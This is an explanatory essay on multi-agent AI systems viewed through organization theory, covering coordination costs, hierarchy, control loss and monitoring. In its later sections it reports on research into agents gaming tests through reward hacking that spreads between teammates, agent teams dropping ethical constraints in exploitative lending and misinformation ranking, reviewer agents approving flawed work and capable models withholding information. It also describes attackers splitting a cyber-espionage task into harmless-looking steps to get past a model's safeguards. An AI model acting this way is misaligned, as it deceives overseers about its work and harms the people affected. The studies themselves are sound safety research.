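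Kim and colleagues' most reliable finding is that extra agents rarely help once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45 percent of tasks. This threshold correctly predicted the effect of adding agents in 94 percent of configurations on two software benchmarks. The final version of their paper presents it as a practical rule for choosing an arrangement of agents and does not claim that it holds universally.

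### Classifying the failures

To classify errors, Kim and colleagues drew on the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which Mert Cemri and others published in 2025. It sorts 14 kinds of failure into three groups. Specification failures come from how people or an orchestrator set up the work, for example when the brief for the login repair omits payments. Misalignment failures occur between agents, for example when the second agent misreads the message. Verification failures include declaring the repair finished without running the payment tests.

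*Multi-Agent AI Systems Are Organizations* bases its claim of an almost perfect match on a taxonomy of this kind, drawn from 1,642 execution traces (logs of what agents did). The match supports using organization theory to describe agent failures. It is weaker evidence that the theory explains them, because broad categories can fit almost any failure after the fact. Williamson made the same complaint about transaction costs. A harder test would be to predict an arrangement's failures before running it. Data from Kim and colleagues suggest that such predictions are possible. Coordination failures occurred at a rate of 1.8 percent under a plain orchestrator and 12.4 percent in the mixed arrangement, which has the most complicated communication rules.

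### Data divided among a hundred agents

One reason to use many agents is that a large body of data won't fit into one context window. *SILO-BENCH* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether teams can overcome this limit. It divided the data for each task among 2 to 100 agents, so that no agent could find the answer alone. In the easiest tasks, such as finding the largest number, one agent can collect a single result from each of the others. Medium tasks require exchanges between neighbours. The hardest, such as sorting a list, may require information from every agent.

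They define relative coordination cost as the share of a lone agent's success that the team loses:

1 − (success rate of *k* agents) / (success rate of one agent with all the data)

On the hardest tasks, the open model GPT-OSS-120B succeeded 80 percent of the time when one agent had all the data and 41 percent when two agents had half each. The relative coordination cost was 1 − 41/80, or about 49 percent.

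| Tasks | Loss with 2 agents | Loss with 50 agents |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Collect one result from each agent | 15.2% | 45.9% |
| Exchange results with neighbours | 31.1% | 80.0% |
| Combine information from everyone | 48.8% | 100% |

The total amount of data grew with the team, so larger tasks were also harder for a single agent. A single agent given as much data as 50 agents held in total solved only 27 percent of the hardest tasks, while the 50 agents solved none. Splitting the data therefore worsened results at a size where a single context window was already becoming inadequate.

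Agents often found a sensible way to communicate without being told how. When looking for the largest number, they sent nearly all their messages to one agent, which acted as a hub. On the hardest tasks, however, having a hub reduced success because it received more data than it could process. The most common failure was stopping too soon. In one team of 100, for example, an agent submitted an answer after contacting only 28 others. In other runs, the agents had all the data they needed but combined it incorrectly.

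The scoring was strict because every agent had to submit the correct answer, while a company often needs only one correct report. The models were also open ones from 2025, and the best of them, DeepSeek-V3.1, succeeded more than twice as often on average as GPT-OSS-120B. Even with a shared file system, DeepSeek-V3.1 succeeded only 32 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent when each agent broadcast its messages to all the others.

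### A shared record that agents can search

*Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) argues that teams scale badly because of how designers connect the agents. In the paper's system, ScaleMAS, agents never message each other directly. They publish their findings as messages in a shared store, search it by content, and open particular messages for more detail. Each search returns at most a fixed number of short messages, so the most it can add to an agent's context window is the same in a team of 100 as in a team of 5. Messages remain available even if the agent that wrote them stops working.

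The hard part is finding the few useful messages among thousands. ScaleMAS ranks each message by how well it matches the search and how often later messages cite it. Each message's citation weight *s* starts at 0, and each new citation raises it to *s* + α(1 − *s*). If α is 0.2, the first citation raises the weight to 0.2 and the second to 0.36. The weight gradually declines if agents stop citing the message. Without this ranking, the accuracy of eight agents on a web research benchmark fell from 60 to 41 percent. This drop may help explain why plain shared files helped so little in Silo-Bench.

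Qi and colleagues tested groups of up to 128 agents using Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model. One task was to find contradictions that the researchers had planted in software documentation. A lone agent found 4 percent of them, 16 agents found 29 percent, and 128 found 51 percent. Agents that debated, or that all read one shared context, found at most 7 percent at any group size. The only other task tested with 128 agents was proving theorems. Most of the improvement there came by 16 agents, and the success rate then levelled off just below 60 percent.

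Extra agents also bring extra attempts, so Qi and colleagues used groups of four to separate the effect of communication from that of more attempts. On web research, four agents that shared nothing reached 38 percent. Giving each a private store raised this to 47 percent, and letting them read each other's messages raised it to 55 percent. About half of the 17-point gain came from communication.

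ScaleMAS shows that reading need not grow with the size of the group, but it is less clear that its approach would help with tasks like those in Silo-Bench. Each ScaleMAS agent could use the task's own tools to look for any fact it needed, so missing a message might only mean repeating some work. In Silo-Bench, each agent held data that no other agent could see, so missing one message could make the answer wrong. The ScaleMAS test with planted contradictions also carried no penalty for false reports, which a real documentation team would have to spend time sorting through.

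### What better models change

The loss from each message appears to fall as models improve. Among the 11 models Sun and colleagues tested, stronger ones consistently lost a smaller share of their success. Training models specifically for teamwork can also help. The same organization that improved results for Avalon-M1, which had this training, lowered the scores of Nemotron 3 Super, a model built from the same base, on 12 of 16 benchmarks.

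More capable agents are not reliably more willing to share information. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) told agents to maximize their group's revenue in a setting where they lost nothing by helping. OpenAI's o3 reached 17 percent of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50 percent. Several capable models withheld information although they gained nothing by doing so, and small incentives to share improved their results. Agents given the same instruction may therefore not pursue the same aim, and the two explanations for why organizations are hard to run may both apply to copies of one model.

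A given arrangement has the same number of channels however good the models are, though a hub that can process more text can serve more agents. Better models also reduce the benefit of a team, because a stronger lone agent leaves less for the others to add. Teams become more worthwhile only if coordination overhead falls faster than that benefit.

Tests from late 2026 suggest that adding agents helps on tasks they can easily divide. In a test by Qi and colleagues, one Claude-5-Sonnet agent found 11 percent of the contradictions in a larger body of documentation, while eight found 58 percent. Programming looks less promising. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reported that two models working together did worse than one alone, and organizations did not improve Avalon-M1's results on coding benchmarks either.

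For Avalon-M1, a team's clearest advantage was speed. When Zarov and colleagues let a lone agent use as many tokens as a team of nine, it recovered about four fifths of the team's gain, but the team reached similar scores in about a third of the estimated time. An operator in a hurry may accept far higher coordination costs than one with a fixed budget. Zarov and colleagues cite OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem, where the group that produced the final proof had around 10,000 agents running at once. Mathematics suits a group of that size because one agent can check another's proof of an intermediate result without repeating the search that led to it.

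## Hierarchy and what is lost in delegation

A hub that spends nearly all its time on messages can share the load with a layer of managers. If it instructs ten managers and each manager instructs ten workers, no agent has more than eleven channels. This is a hierarchy, in which members follow a superior's instructions instead of responding to prices or agreeing among themselves. The drawback is that an instruction passes through several agents before anyone acts on it.

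### Why hierarchies form

In *A Formal Theory of the Employment Relationship* (1951), Herbert Simon modelled when it is better to hire someone who will follow orders within limits, an arrangement Coase had described, than to fix the task in advance. He called the range of orders an employee will follow the "area of acceptance".

Suppose a company will need either a security audit or a new payments page next month, with equal probability. The one it needs will be worth 10,000 dollars and the other 2,000. If the contract fixes the task today, the company can expect 6,000 dollars of value. If it can wait until it knows what it needs and then give the order, it gets 10,000. The authority to choose later is therefore worth up to 4,000 dollars, provided the worker doesn't much mind which task it gets. AI agents rarely object to a change of task. Their area of acceptance, meaning the range of orders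 they will follow, depends mainly on training, because developers teach models to refuse some tasks, such as helping with fraud.

Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) offers an explanation of why organizations have layers, using a story about two watchmakers whose watches have 1,000 parts. The first assembles each watch in a single run, and an unfinished watch falls apart at any interruption. The second builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch. If there is a one percent chance of an interruption each time a part is added, the first watchmaker completes about 43 in a million of the watches he starts (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰), while the second completes about 90 percent of the units he starts (0.99¹⁰). Simon estimated that the first would take about 4,000 times as long to finish a watch.

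Dividing the work this way requires largely self-contained units. Simon called a system "nearly decomposable" if the components within each part interact strongly but the parts interact only weakly with each other. Most software is nearly decomposable, but the weak interactions still matter. A manager can sensibly give the login page and the payments page to different agents, but payments will still fail if the login agent cuts the session time limit to 20 seconds.

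Luis Garicano's *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (2000) gives another reason for layers, which is that expertise is expensive. Workers learn to solve the common problems and pass the rest up to an expert, who doesn't spend time on anything routine. In a simple version of the model, each worker meets one problem a day and can't solve a share *u* of them, and each question takes up a fraction *h* of the expert's day. One expert can then support

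*n* = 1 / (*uh*)

workers. If workers fail on 10 percent of problems and a question takes 5 percent of a day, an expert can support 200 of them. If they fail on 40 percent, the number falls to 50. For a human firm, reducing *u* means training people. The operator of an agent system can reduce it by paying for a better model.

### Control loss

Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, argued that layers also limit how large a firm can grow. Suppose a share *x* of a superior's intent survives each time it passes down a layer. The next layer receives *x* of what the superior wanted, the one below receives *x* of that, and after *L* layers the share that remains is *x*^*L*. The rest is the control loss. If every superior has *s* subordinates, *L* layers are enough to direct *s*^*L* workers. With ten subordinates each:

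| Workers | Layers | Intent that survives, *x* = 0.9 | Intent that survives, *x* = 0.99 |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| 1,000 | 3 | 73% | 97% |
| 1,000,000 | 6 | 53% | 94% |

Multiplying the number of workers by a thousand only doubles the number of layers, so the loss grows slowly with size. The loss is much more sensitive to *x*. Suppose a worker who carried out the intent perfectly would produce 1.50 dollars for each dollar of cost, and that output falls in proportion to the intent lost. Ignoring the cost of managers, the firm makes money as long as 1.5*x*^*L* is above 1. At *x* = 0.9 it can have three layers but not four. At *x* = 0.99 it can have 40, so the number of layers is no longer a practical limit.

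The result also depends on how superiors check the work. The economists Guillermo Calvo and Stanislaw Wellisz showed that the height of the hierarchy may limit a firm's size if employees can tell when someone is monitoring them, but not if they can't.

An operator can brief a million AI agents directly by putting the same document in each one's context window, and pays only for the tokens. A chief executive can't personally brief a million people, so the message has to pass through managers. But designers often leave most of the document out, because a long brief uses up space in the context window and distracts the agent from a narrow task.

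The formula also represents intent as a quantity that shrinks, but a brief usually contains separate requirements, each of which an agent either passes on or doesn't. If there are *k* requirements and each survives a layer with probability *x*, independently of the others, the chance that all of them survive *L* layers is *x*^*kL*. With five requirements and three layers, this chance is 86 percent at *x* = 0.99 and only 21 percent at *x* = 0.9. An organization can therefore preserve most of the requirements and still lose the most important one.

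### Hundreds of agents in one codebase

Cursor, which sells an AI programming tool, tried several arrangements of agents in an attempt to build a web browser from scratch. Wilson Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (January 2026) describes the early results, and Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* (February 2026) goes through each design.

At first, Cursor gave all the agents equal status. Each one locked a shared file, claimed a task in it and released the lock. Agents held the lock too long or forgot to release it, and 20 of them did about as much work as one to three. Cursor then dropped the locks and made an update fail if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This reduced the waiting, but the agents still chose small, safe changes, and none took responsibility for a hard problem or for the browser as a whole, so Cursor added ranks.

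| Arrangement | What happened |
| :- | :- |
| Equal agents with a shared file | Most agents waited, and nobody took on difficult work |
| A planner, an executor in charge of workers, and a judge | The slowest worker delayed each round, and the plan couldn't change partway through |
| One executor that also planned, with no judge | It did tasks itself, started too few workers and declared success too early |
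| Planners that appoint subplanners, with separate workers | Cursor kept this one |

According to Lin, the combined executor failed because it had too many jobs at once, including planning, research, reviewing code and merging changes. In the design Cursor kept, a root planner is responsible for the whole project and writes no code. It can hand part of the project to a subplanner, which can appoint subplanners of its own. Each worker takes one task, works on a private copy of the code and communicates with nobody until it has finished. It then reports its findings, concerns and any departures from the instructions to the planner that requested the task.

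These reports allow corrections that the control-loss formula leaves out, since it assumes that intent only travels downwards. If they let planners correct half of what goes wrong at each layer, an *x* of 0.9 becomes 0.95, and 74 percent of the intent survives six layers instead of 53 percent.

The system ran for a week without human intervention and made up to 1,000 commits (saved changes to the code) an hour. Simon Willison, a programmer who interviewed Lin, reports that each machine ran about 300 agents at a time. The agents wrote more than a million lines of code. Cursor expected the browser to have faults and did not intend it for outside use.

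Many of the browser's faults came from Cursor's instructions. The agents were told to implement the web's technical specifications, so they spent their time on obscure features. They neglected speed until Lin explicitly asked for it and enforced time limits. The browser was supposed to be built from scratch, but the agents used existing software libraries until a later version of the instructions named the forbidden ones. They followed their instructions closely, so the intent was lost mainly when a person put it into words, rather than as it passed between layers of agents.

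Lin tried these designs one after another and changed the prompts along the way, so this was not a controlled comparison. Lin thinks the prompts mattered more than the models or the surrounding software. The reports are still useful evidence about what fails, because Cursor had a commercial reason to find an arrangement that worked and abandoned several that looked reasonable.

### A compiler without an orchestrator

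A project at Anthropic did well without a managing agent. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (February 2026), Nicholas Carlini describes setting 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a processor. The work took two weeks, nearly 2,000 sessions and just under $20,000. The resulting compiler has 100,000 lines of code and can compile the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system for three kinds of processor.

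Carlini's agents also used locks, but each lock covered a single task. An agent claimed a task by creating a small file with the task's name, and if the file already existed, it picked another task. At Cursor, every agent needed the same file, so one forgetful agent could hold up the rest. This difference probably explains much of the contrast, though the two projects also used different models.

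The work suited a team of equals as long as it came in independent pieces. Carlini supplied a large collection of tests, and while hundreds of them were failing, each agent could choose a different one to fix. Then the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, a single huge task that was not, in Simon's terms, nearly decomposable. All 16 ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes.

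Carlini solved this with a new test, without appointing a manager. The test compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC, an established compiler, and the rest, chosen at random, with the agents' compiler. If the kernel then failed to run, the fault was in the randomly chosen files. Each agent now had a different set of files to search, so they could work in parallel again. Later, the agents needed a further technique to find pairs of files that failed only in combination.

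No agent was therefore in charge of the team, but Carlini directed it from outside. He chose the goal, wrote or found the tests, and gave some agents special jobs, such as removing duplicate code or criticizing the design. Every agent received the tests directly, so their content could not get lost in layers of delegation, but this did not protect anything the tests left out. The compiler passes 99 percent of most standard test collections, yet it produces slower programs than GCC does with all optimizations switched off. Carlini also judged the code to be well below what an expert would write.

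Task locks create extra work. In a smaller project, kiankyars (2026) used lock files to coordinate six agents, two each from Claude, Codex and Gemini, as they rebuilt the database program SQLite. Of the 154 commits, 84 (54.5 percent) only claimed, released or cleared up locks. Those commits were probably a much smaller share of the work, since creating a lock takes far less effort than writing code.

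### When planners multiply

Larger teams need more planners, and planners, like workers, can fail to coordinate. Cursor reported in July 2026 that a new version of its system peaked at around 1,000 commits per second. At that speed, two planners sometimes independently built the same feature in different places, which Cursor calls "split-brain design". To prevent this, agents now record decisions in shared documents. Code that depends on a decision cites the document, and the compiler checks the reference.

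The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* (2026) describes a test in which Cursor's old and new agent systems rebuilt SQLite from its 835-page manual. With Grok 4.5, the old system accumulated more than 70,000 conflicts between changes, and 1,173 agents clashed over a single file. The new system had fewer than 1,000 conflicts in total. Among other changes, Cursor had also altered how agents resolve conflicts and split up large files, so the test can't isolate the benefit of the shared documents.

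The same experiment bears on Garicano's argument about expensive expertise. When GPT-5.5 did both the planning and coding, the job cost $10,565. With Claude Opus 4.8 as the planner and the much cheaper Composer 2.5 as the workers, it cost $1,339. Both arrangements eventually passed every test. Opus produced a small share of the tokens in the mixed arrangement but accounted for two thirds of its cost. Garicano's workers meet each problem first and pass the hard ones up, whereas Cursor's planner has to anticipate the hard parts and settle them before the workers begin. When Claude Fable 5 was the planner, it used fewer tokens than Opus, but the workers needed far more and the total cost was higher.

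### Review gates

An organization can also try to limit losses by having a superior approve work before it goes further. Cursor appointed an integrator to check every change and combine it with the rest, but hundreds of workers had to wait for one reviewer, so Cursor removed the role. Requiring every commit to be free of errors also failed. A single typo could stop the whole system because many agents left their tasks and got in each other's way trying to fix it. Cursor now accepts a small, steady number of errors and recommends a final round of repairs before release.

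*When Agents Evolve, Institutions Follow* (Fei, Guo and Xiao, 2026) tested review more systematically by turning seven historical forms of government into arrangements of agents and comparing them with a lone agent. In a pipeline, each agent passes its work to the next, and a gate is a reviewer that can reject that work. In the Edo form, named after the shogunate that ruled Japan until 1868, several agents work in parallel on separate parts of the task. The Athenian form puts proposals to seven voters. The scores below are average success rates in percent on PinchBench, a set of 23 short tasks such as drafting emails and handling files.

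| Form | Arrangement | MiniMax M2.5 | Kimi K2.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Lone agent | None | 31.1 | 21.7 | 63.8 |
| Qin-Han China | Pipeline | 79.5 | 30.2 | 65.3 |
| Soviet Union | Pipeline | 61.6 | 8.7 | 63.4 |
| Mongol Empire | Pipeline | 59.3 | 67.3 | 46.3 |
| Tang China | One gate | 88.2 | 21.6 | 27.2 |
| United States | Five gates | 43.0 | 13.0 | 51.1 |
| Edo Japan | Parallel | 83.7 | 12.3 | 87.7 |
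| Athens | Vote | 68.4 | 12.9 | 57.9 |

Each model's best and worst scores are more than 57 percentage points apart, and each model does best under a different form of government. MiniMax's 57.1-point gap is between the Tang form and the lone agent. Among the seven forms of government alone, its gap is 45.2 points. Kimi's 58.6-point gap and Gemini's 60.5-point gap are each between two forms of government.

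The Tang form shows why a review step can help a team or stall it. Its reviewer, named after the chancellery that checked imperial edicts, sends rejected plans back for revision. With MiniMax, the reviewer usually approved plans quickly, and no task scored zero. With Kimi, the reviewer rejected plans up to 15 times in a row, and 18 of the 23 tasks reached the limit of 32 steps without approval. If a reviewer approves each version with probability *p*, a plan needs 1/*p* reviews on average, which is 1.25 when *p* is 0.8 but 20 when *p* is 0.05.

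In the American form, a rejection ends the task. If five reviewers in sequence each approve 90 percent of the sound proposals they see, only 59 percent of sound proposals pass all five. Control loss compounds in the same way, but here the reviewers cause the loss by rejecting sound proposals.

These results show that the arrangement can matter a great deal, but the rankings are less certain. Each score comes from one run, and a ten-point difference can depend on two or three tasks. The agents in each form also had different behavioral instructions, so the arrangement was not the only thing that varied. On a harder benchmark of 104 multi-step tasks, the gaps shrank to between 8 and 12 points, and simple pipelines did best. Kimi averaged 51 percent there but only 23.5 percent on the short tasks. Fei and colleagues infer from this that the benchmarks test different abilities. It may also mean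 that some of Kimi's low scores reflect trouble with the format of the short tasks more than bad government.

### An ethical constraint that nobody passed on

A coding team usually discovers a lost requirement when a test fails, but an ethical requirement may disappear without any such signal. *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined whether teams of agents keep to the standards their members follow when working alone. Several of the researchers work at Anthropic, whose models are central to the study.

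They set 12 tasks in which a business goal conflicts with an ethical one. Ten went to an AI consultancy whose managers, specialists and interns communicated by email. Each of these was based on a case in which a US federal agency took action against a company or a person. The other two went to a software team where a project manager divided the work and the coders approved each other's changes. One of the team's tasks was to recommend news articles that attract many views without spreading misinformation. The other was to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, when treating a patient costs eight times as much as discharging one.

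For comparison, a single agent did each job. In the consultancy tasks, the researchers gave it a prompt listing the same roles and asked it to simulate a discussion among them. They ran each consultancy task 15 times and each software task 50 times. Seven AI models from different developers graded the consultancy's proposals from 1 to 7 on business value and on ethics, using criteria adapted from the constitution that Anthropic publishes for Claude. The researchers measured the results of the software tasks directly, for example by the percentage of sepsis cases missed.

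With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams did better on business and worse on ethics than lone agents. In one scenario, a bank asked how to earn more from its most profitable borrowers, many of whom were poor or belonged to minorities and often paid late fees. In one run, the lone agent refused to target them and proposed financial education and fairer loans, which scored 2 for business and 7 for ethics. A team proposed searching for customers in postal areas with household incomes below 45,000 dollars and offering them loans with an 18-month refinancing cycle. It also planned to document the bank's reasons in case regulators asked. The team's proposal scored 5.5 for business and 2.5 for ethics. The averages across runs showed a similar pattern. On a scale from 0 to 1, *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, a summary of the study by Shen, Zhu and colleagues,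 reports scores of 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics for the lone agent, and 0.8 and 0.35 for the team.

Across the ten consultancy scenarios, lone agents scored 2.92 points higher on ethics than teams. Refusals explain part of this gap, because a refusal earns nearly full marks for ethics and lone agents refused more often. When Shen and colleagues removed every refusal, the gap was still 2.27 points, so about 78 percent of the original gap came from proposals that did what the client asked.

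AI graders might prefer the cautious wording of a lone agent, so the researchers also paid people to rate 74 of the proposals. The raters did not know which kind of system had written each proposal, and were told to judge what would happen if someone carried it out. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave the lone agents 0.72 and the teams 0.38. This gap is large, though smaller than the one from the AI graders, who gave the same proposals 0.85 and 0.42. Each proposal had only one human rater, and none of the raters was an ethicist.

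### How the constraint disappeared

Agents with a broad role in the consultancy often raised ethical concerns, while those with a narrow task, such as searching the web or projecting revenue, completed it without considering the ethics. An agent whose manager asks for a revenue forecast for poor borrowers is given ordinary arithmetic and can't tell from the request what the forecast is for. The lone agent had the whole plan in its context window and considered the ethics explicitly.

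Agents that objected had little effect. Other agents ignored their emails and sometimes left them out of later messages. In Simon's terms, the plan lay outside some agents' area of acceptance, but the organization could go ahead without them because other agents would do each part. Some objectors also kept helping with the proposal, adding warnings or compliance advice but leaving the harmful recommendation in place.

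The software team provides an extreme case. In one run of the news task, the team's documentation gave the goal of minimizing misinformation, while a different agent wrote the code that ranked articles. That code gave each article a score of

0.7 × misinformation + 0.3 × confidence

and put the highest scores first. As a result, 88 percent of the top 50 articles were misinformation, against 20 percent for the lone agent's system. The team's articles attracted 4.1 million views and the lone agent's 2.7 million. This looks more like a misunderstanding than a decision to sacrifice accuracy for views, since the formula would make sense for choosing which articles a moderator should check first. Counting it as misalignment is still reasonable for someone who cares about what the system does, but the remedy would be better coordination.

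The coders had to approve each other's work and could reject it, but this did not close the gap. In another run of the news task, an agent proposed a method that would maximize misinformation and asked a colleague to approve it. The colleague had designed a more balanced method itself, but approved the proposal without mentioning the inconsistency. Reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve the work if it passed. Shen and colleagues suggest that review may even make agents less careful, because each can treat ethics as someone else's job.

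This evidence concerns ordinary peer approval. Shen and colleagues did not test an agent whose only job was to watch for ethical problems across the whole project, but they propose such monitors for future work. Cursor's newer system gives some reason to expect that better review would help. It gave one reviewer the worker's full transcript, another only the finished work and a third only the codebase. None caught everything, but together they were more reliable.

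The explanation also needs testing. It comes from reading transcripts, which can show that a narrow task omitted the ethical goal but not that the omission caused the low score. An experimenter could include the goal in every sub-task and measure how much of the gap remains.

Someone can misuse a team by deliberately dividing its work. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, the Cooperative AI Foundation warns that a group may lack the safety properties of its members. It cites GTG-1002, an incident Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which attackers used Claude for a cyber-espionage campaign and broke the work into steps that each looked harmless.

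### Which organizations showed the gap

If each layer loses a fixed share of intent, tall hierarchies should behave worse than flat teams. Shen and colleagues compared 90 consultancies of 3 to 16 agents with hierarchical, flat, hub-and-spoke and random structures. Structure had only a small effect, with hierarchies and hubs scoring slightly lower on both business and ethics. The number of agents instructed to ignore ethics mattered far more. In the software tasks, teams of two, four and eight Opus 4.1 agents scored about 0.75 to 0.85, compared with 0.95 for a single agent. Most of the loss seems to occur when the work is first divided. No team was large enough to test Williamson's prediction about many layers.

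The choice of model made a large difference. The researchers repeated the tasks with Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had evaluated specifically for safety in agentic work. The table shows how far the lone agent led in ethics, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Tasks | Lead with Opus 4.1 | Lead with Opus 4.5 |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Consultancy | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.154 | 0.007 |
| News recommendation | 0.142 | 0.142 |

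The gap almost vanished in the consultancy and the hospital. In the news task, the lone agent and the team both behaved better with the newer model, by about 0.21, so the gap stayed the same. The averages also don't show that a few Opus 4.5 teams still produced proposals with very low ethics scores in two consultancy scenarios, one about a car plant and one about an election.

Claude Sonnet 4 showed gaps like those of Opus 4.1 in the consultancy, but the two OpenAI models did not show a general gap. Lone GPT-4.1 agents scored about as low on ethics as GPT-4.1 teams. GPT-5-Mini teams did worse at business because their members often failed to send emails in the right format. The OpenAI models had not been trained on Claude's constitution, so Shen and colleagues also graded them against OpenAI's published rules for its models. Gaps again appeared in only some scenarios, including the bank scenario,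 where the gap was 1.4 points.

Shen and colleagues tested two kinds of AI organization, and accept that with other tasks or designs a team might behave better than a lone agent. They call enforcement cases an imperfect guide to what is wrong. They also expect real projects to involve many more documents than their tests did. Because they chose tasks in which profit and ethics conflict, the results can't show how often a working organization would face such a conflict. All five models they tested date from 2025, and the improvement between Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5 took only a few months.

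The coding projects suggest keeping a constraint from getting lost by attaching it to the shared work instead of passing it down. When new features kept breaking Carlini's compiler, automatic checks applied to every agent's changes, whatever its task. A news service could similarly block any ranking system that puts too much misinformation in its top 50 articles, if it has reliable labels for misinformation. It is much harder to write a test for whether a loan plan exploits poor borrowers. To prevent such a plan, an organization needs someone who can see all of it and has the power to stop it.

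## Monitoring work and penalizing breaches

A monitor is someone who can see a whole project and stop it. In *Production, Information Costs, and Economic Organization* (1972), the economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz argued that firms exist largely because teams need a monitor. Their argument assumes that people would rather do less work, so it is unclear how much of it applies to AI agents.

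### Why teams need a monitor

Alchian and Demsetz gave the example of two men lifting heavy cargo into a truck. Anyone can count the crates they load in a day, but the count doesn't show how hard each man lifted. A man who eases off gets all the benefit of resting but bears only part of the loss in output. Alchian and Demsetz called this team production, where the members produce more together than they would separately, and nobody can tell from the result how much each one contributed.

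Everyone in the team would be better off if nobody shirked, so it can help to have one person stop lifting and watch the others. This monitor judges what each member puts in, sets their pay and replaces those who do too little. But the monitor can shirk too. Alchian and Demsetz proposed letting the monitor keep whatever remains after paying everyone else. A careless monitor then loses money, so nobody needs to watch the monitor. In a traditional firm, this person is the owner.

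They also disagreed with Coase about employers' orders. They argued that an employer who tells a secretary to type a letter has no more power than a shopper who tells a grocer which brand of tuna to hand over, since the employer can only stop dealing with the secretary, and the shopper with the grocer.

A company can measure its AI agents' input far more easily than a foreman can measure workers' input, because its logs record every file an agent opened and every token it used. But the logs don't show whether the work served the company's goal, and the company would probably have another agent read them all. Alchian and Demsetz trust the monitor because it keeps the profit, and that agent wouldn't keep any.

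### Why sharing the output is not enough

Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, showed that a team without a monitor can't get full effort from its members by paying them out of what they produce if the team's total output is all that anyone can observe. Moral hazard is the temptation to act against another's interest when one's actions are hard to observe.

Suppose ten people divide their output equally, and an extra hour of work by any of them would add 30 dollars to it. If the worker would need 20 dollars to make up for the effort, the team as a whole gains from the extra hour. But the worker would receive only 3 of the 30 dollars, so they don't work it.

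No other way of dividing the money solves this. *Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004) sets out the proof. At the best level of effort for the team, holding back the last dollar's worth of output saves a worker a dollar's worth of effort. To prevent this, the team must cut that worker's pay by at least a dollar. It can't tell who held back, so it has to cut the pay of all ten, by at least 10 dollars in total. But a team that always pays out everything it produces can cut total pay only by the amount output fell, which is one dollar.

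The solution is to let someone outside the team keep some of the money. Suppose full effort costs each of the ten workers the equivalent of 60 dollars, and together they produce 1,000 dollars. An outside owner promises each worker 70 dollars if output reaches 1,000, and nothing if it falls short. A worker who slacks saves at most 60 dollars but loses 70, so everyone has a reason to work, and the owner keeps 300. Holmstrom concluded that firms whose owners are partly separate from their workers have an advantage over partnerships that distribute all their output.

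The arrangement gives the owner a reason to want the team to fail. If output is 999 dollars, the owner pays nobody and keeps all of it, so the owner could profit by bribing one worker with 100 dollars to ease off. *The Moral Hazard of Budget-Breaking* (1984) uses this moral hazard to explain why firms rely on active monitoring more often than on such schemes, even though supervision is expensive.

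### Agents that do not mind working

Holmstrom's result depends on effort being unpleasant, so his problem disappears if designers can build agents that don't dislike work. Border writes *v*(*a*) for the pay that would just compensate a worker for effort *a*, and assumes that it rises with *a*. For an agent that doesn't dislike work, *v* is zero at every level of effort. No pay cut is then needed to discourage slacking, and an equal split, or no pay at all, is compatible with full effort.

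An agent that works hard may still work at the wrong thing. Developers often train models by rewarding a measurable result, such as code that passes its tests. Hadfield and Koh note that this training can make a model's behaviour even less predictable, because specifying a reward is so complex. An agent that has learned to pursue the score will do honest work when that is the easiest way to pass, but otherwise it may exploit a flaw in the grading, which researchers call reward hacking. The operator sees only that the tests passed, much as Holmstrom's team sees only its total output.

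*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested how often agents do this and whether they pick it up from each other. The experiments involved 20,111 agents, counting an agent again in each round it worked. Each agent received a programming problem whose visible tests contained one wrong answer, so every correct solution failed. The instructions told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task and forbade tailoring the code to the tests, so an agent could pass every test only by disobeying.

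Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. Vaid then told some lone agents that the system accepts any code that passes the visible tests. This information made honest work no more tiring, but 30 of the 68 agents that received it cheated, compared with 4 of the 68 that did not.

Cheating also spread through shared records. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. In 12 networks of 256 agents each, where each agent could see the code of six neighbours, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. But when the same networks moved to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

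Models differed a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a teammate's accepted cheat. The setting was extreme, since honest agents had no way to pass and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. We therefore can't infer from the rates how often a working organization would face the problem. But the experiments show that something very like moral hazard can arise without a dislike of work.

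### How much work to inspect

A monitor who can't check everything can check a sample and penalize the breaches it finds. Let *q* be the share of work that the monitor inspects, *d* the chance that an inspection detects a breach, *P* the penalty, and *G* what the agent gains from the breach. If the agent keeps the gain even when caught, a breach doesn't pay on average as long as

*q* × *d* × *P* ≥ *G*

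With a gain of 10, a penalty of 100 and a detection rate of 50 percent, *q* must be at least 10 / (0.5 × 100) = 0.2, so the monitor must inspect at least a fifth of the work.

| Gain | Penalty | Detection rate | Share of work to inspect |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| 10 | 100 | 50% | 20% |
| 10 | 100 | 25% | 40% |
| 10 | 50 | 50% | 40% |
| 10 | 20 | 50% | 100% |
| 10 | 15 | 50% | No share is enough |

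A heavy penalty can make up for rare inspections, but frequent inspections can't make up for a penalty that is too small.

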